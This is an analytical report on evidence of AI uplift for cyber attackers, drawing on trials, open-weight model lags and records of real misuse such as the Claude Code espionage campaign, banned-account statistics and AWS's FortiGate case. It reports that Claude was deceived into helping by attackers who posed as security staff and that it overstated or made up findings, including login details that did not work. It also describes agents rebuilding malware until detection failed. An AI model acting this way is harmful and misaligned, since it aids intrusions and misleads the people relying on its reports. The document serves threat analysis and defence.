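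Attackers can also use models that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months. They are cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easy to bypass.

If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, a downloadable equivalent would appear between March and June 2027. This is a rough projection, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether downloadable models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability. AISI gave that warning about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, before Astra existed.

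Some attackers combine freely available hacking agents with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to closed ones, rather than waiting for the best models, according to the NCSC (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

### Judging results and staying hidden

It is easy to judge whether an agent has opened a locked file, but harder to judge whether the file is genuine, up to date or worth anything. The false reports from ARTEMIS would have wasted a novice's time, and perhaps led the novice to demand money over data they didn't have. Better models reduce this problem by proving that their attacks work, but this doesn't show whether what they took is valuable.

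These tests cover avoiding detection less than any other part of an attack. Nobody defended RAND's challenges or AISI's networks. At the university, the IT staff knew about the experiment and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

Detection could change the results a great deal because agents try so many things. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of alerting a defender, who then stops the attack. An agent that takes 300 actions would finish unnoticed only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If an expert could tell it which 200 of those actions to skip, its chance would rise to 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). In this example, better ideation helps mainly by reducing the risk of detection, and a skilled person might contribute a lot even though the agent could eventually succeed alone on an undefended network.

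The calculation assumes that defenders react in time. An agent that works through the night, or follows eight leads at once, may finish before anyone reads the alerts. Defenders can use AI to respond faster too, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns that they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The tests with active defenders that Sperisen and colleagues want could show how much these effects offset each other, but they would cost much more, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

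## What records of real attacks show

Real attackers choose their own targets, work against defenders and face the consequences of their models' mistakes. Records of what criminals and spies did with AI can therefore test the findings from trials and competitions. But these records don't include similar attackers working without AI for comparison, and most come from companies that sell AI models or security products.

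### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

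The human operators chose the targets. Claude, working as an agent, then studied each network, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attacks, and sorted the stolen data by its value. The operators also decided whether to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details to go further into the network, and which data to take. They had persuaded Claude to take part by posing as security staff doing defensive tests.

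Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but doesn't explain how it weighed a person's decision against a command from the agent. It gives working times for two examples. In one, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In the other, the agent spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did between 1% and 14% of the work in these examples.

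These percentages don't measure uplift. If people would otherwise have done all the work, cutting their share to 10–20% would let the same team run five to ten times as many operations. The gain would be smaller if the agent did much work that people would have skipped, or if people had to redo some of the agent's work.

The attackers had to check Claude's findings, because it often overstated them and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS, the agent tested on a university network, had the same weakness.

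The group was already well funded and well organised, so the case is better evidence that AI helps skilled attackers work faster and at larger scale than that it gives them new abilities. The group mostly used free, standard security tools. Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups could now do the same was a prediction.

Outside experts questioned how autonomous the operation had been, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* adds that critics thought Anthropic had played down the human role, and that some suspected a marketing tactic. Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other investigators check its account. The dispute is also partly about whether to count actions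 or decisions, because the agent carried out most of the actions while people made most of the decisions that Anthropic describes as critical.

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave the group the company's maximum risk score and again described Claude Code as an autonomous operator.

### What banned users wanted from Claude

Guru and colleagues also studied a much larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's uses of Claude according to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

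| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help writing and disguising software, which looks like variant generation with some refinement. Far fewer used Claude to move through a network they had already entered.

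AI may still be a substantial help inside a network, because many of the 832 people may never have got that far, as in RAND's attack chains. If only 80 of them had reached a network with other machines to attack, the 54 who used Claude for such attacks would be about two-thirds of that group. Anthropic may also have missed more of this activity, because commands inside a network can look like ordinary administration.

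Attackers seem to be using AI more inside networks. Between the first and second halves of the year, searches for user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common, while tool development became 12% less common. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, although Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of that increase.

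They also report that technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28²). They take this as evidence that skilled attackers don't necessarily get the most uplift. The correlation is weak evidence of who gained most, though, because the score combines how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed and how much harm could follow, and nobody measured what these users could have done without Claude.

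### Planning attacks and writing tools

The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers most often use AI for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do. Some asked for charts of who worked in a company's finance or security department, which could help them choose whom to deceive. Anthropic's findings may differ because of the products involved, since 80% of the accounts in its study had used Claude Code, a programming tool. Google gives no figures for how common each use was.

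Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a case with stronger evidence that AI helps with ideation. A Chinese-speaking group set up agents to examine the software inside network devices, suggest where it might be weak, write attacks and test them on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in a month. Some may not have been real, but in related work on a security product, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own lab. People chose the products and built the workflow, and the agents did much of the searching.

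In Google's best-known case, it is less clear whether AI found the flaw. In May, Google reported an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI. The code had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score, all typical of a language model. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and asked the model to write the exploit. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistake in the software's logic, a kind that language models are good at spotting and ordinary scanners tend to miss. That makes AI discovery plausible, but people find such mistakes too.

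A Russian espionage group used AI agents to produce variants more systematically. According to Anthropic, the agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware, and when one did, they changed and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. This work was well suited to software because detection clearly showed that a version had failed. It also addressed the bottleneck that Google DeepMind's researchers had identified for malware. Anthropic doesn't say how often the rebuilt versions went undetected on victims' machines.

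Some attackers tried many variants of an attack but had few ideas that worked. A Russian-speaking criminal found one way into an AI company, then tried slight variations of it against about 30 others in four days. The same person tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

### Debugging and work inside networks

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an unusually good record of where AI stopped helping an attacker. The attacker, a Russian-speaking person or very small group, left plans, tools and notes on a publicly accessible server. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this attacker got into more than 600 network security devices, about 15 a day, in over 55 countries.

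AI wrote detailed plans with time estimates and expected success rates, and the commands in them were technically accurate. But the attacker struggled when a target didn't match the plan. The notes record repeated failures against systems that were up to date or had closed the connections the attack needed. AWS says the attacker couldn't debug a failed attempt or find a creative way around it, and usually moved on to an easier target.

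This closely resembles what happened to novices in the hacking contests, who could follow a model's suggestions but got stuck when the approach was wrong. It also supports the idea that refinement held back the novices in RAND's trial.

Later that spring, a French-speaking activist working alone used Claude to write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and tested it in a lab that Claude had helped build. The attack worked on at least four websites. This case may have gone differently from the one AWS describes because the activist was more skilled than that attacker. Another possible reason is that the activist used agents that could test their own work, while AWS mostly describes AI writing plans, tools and commands.

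Criminals also delegated work inside victims' systems to AI agents. Anthropic describes people linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who gave agents a general goal and let them examine the system, write scripts and keep trying. The operators often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. In one intrusion, they used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in 34 hours.

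Google has reported similar speeds. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers took over a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours. These times come from cases that investigators chose to describe, and nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without agents.

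Attackers have also automated some of the checking that the 2025 espionage group had to do by hand. The ShinyHunters affiliates tested stolen login details in batches, and the criminal who attacked AI companies had a workflow that retested whatever its agents found. Software can check logins easily because each one either works or doesn't. But Anthropic says people still reviewed the results, chose the targets and decided how to make money.

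### Skilled and less skilled attackers

These attackers had very different backgrounds, but many of them reached a large number of targets.

| Attacker | Background | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group in Anthropic's 2025 report | Sponsored by the Chinese state | About 30 targets, a handful of intrusions |
| Russian espionage group | Linked to a known state group | More than 20 targets, mail stolen from at least 8 organisations |
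| Chinese-speaking group | Included two computing students | About 50 targets, at least 3 with stolen data or internal access |
| French-speaking activist | One person | 42 targets, internal access to at least 14 |
| Attacker described by AWS | Low to medium skill | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries |

The activist got into at least a third of the targets, probably a higher share than the Chinese state group did. But a political party's website may be much easier to break into than a government agency, so we can't rank the attackers by ability from these shares.

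Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The activist's campaign fits that claim, but Anthropic doesn't report what the activist could do without AI. One of the two students was not a novice, having interned at a security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

The attacker AWS describes is better evidence about low skill, because the notes included failures as well as successes. But the 600 devices had weak passwords and login pages open to the internet, and an ordinary script can try common passwords on thousands of machines. AI probably helped by writing such scripts, and the programs for processing what they collected, for someone who would have struggled to write them. That is a real gain, but it mostly let the attacker reach more easy targets.

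Two articles on Google's September findings describe the benefit to attackers differently. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) emphasises how much more small groups can do, while National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes the current advantage as efficiency. Both can be true if AI lets small groups carry out familiar attacks on a scale that used to require a large team. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and that people directed every step of several of the most serious ones.

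### Missing cases and uncertain attribution

An AI company sees only what people do with its own models. The attacker AWS describes used at least two commercial AI services, so no single provider could have seen the whole operation. No AI company can see what someone does with a downloadable model on a private computer. The French-speaking activist used stolen access keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' real owners.

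Investigators also hear more about attacks that succeed. A beginner who asks a chatbot for help, gets nowhere and gives up leaves little to investigate. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable examples it found and "aren't typical misuse". The hacking cases in its 2026 report may also understate what attackers with the best models could do, because none involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

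Even a complete list of attacks that used AI wouldn't measure uplift. If 90% of attackers used AI and it made no difference to their chances of success, about 90% of successful attacks would still involve AI. To measure AI's effect, investigators would need to know how often similar attackers succeed without it.

Companies have commercial reasons to make the threat sound serious. Google published its November findings alongside *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes Google's AI security product. Anthropic argues that the abilities attackers misuse also make Claude crucial for defence. These motives don't make their accounts false, and admitting that spies used its product can hurt an AI company's reputation. But outside confirmation is valuable. According to Anthropic, Microsoft separately described one of the Russian group's methods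 in July 2026. That supports the account of the attack, but not necessarily of AI's part in it.

### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

Counts of software flaws avoid some of these biases because they don't depend on seeing anyone's conversations with a model. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws and concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly flaws are found and exploited, and which types are found.

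A recorded flaw may never be used in an attack, so the numbers of recorded and exploited flaws need to be considered separately. Suppose that organisations record 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and that attackers exploit 1% of them in both years. The share stays the same, but the number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000. If the extra flaws had all been too minor or obscure for attackers to use, the share would have fallen to 0.5%.

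Even a real doubling in the number of exploited flaws wouldn't show that AI had doubled the number of successful attacks. Each flaw is counted once, whether attackers use it against one victim or ten thousand. Attackers without AI can also exploit flaws that defenders found with AI. But an early count could be too low, because attackers may not have exploited the newest flaws yet.

Attackers who read about a published flaw can skip part of the ideation. They still have to build a working attack and find systems whose owners haven't installed the fix. AI agents can now do at least some of this alone. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one attack framework exploited flaws that already had fixes, without human input.
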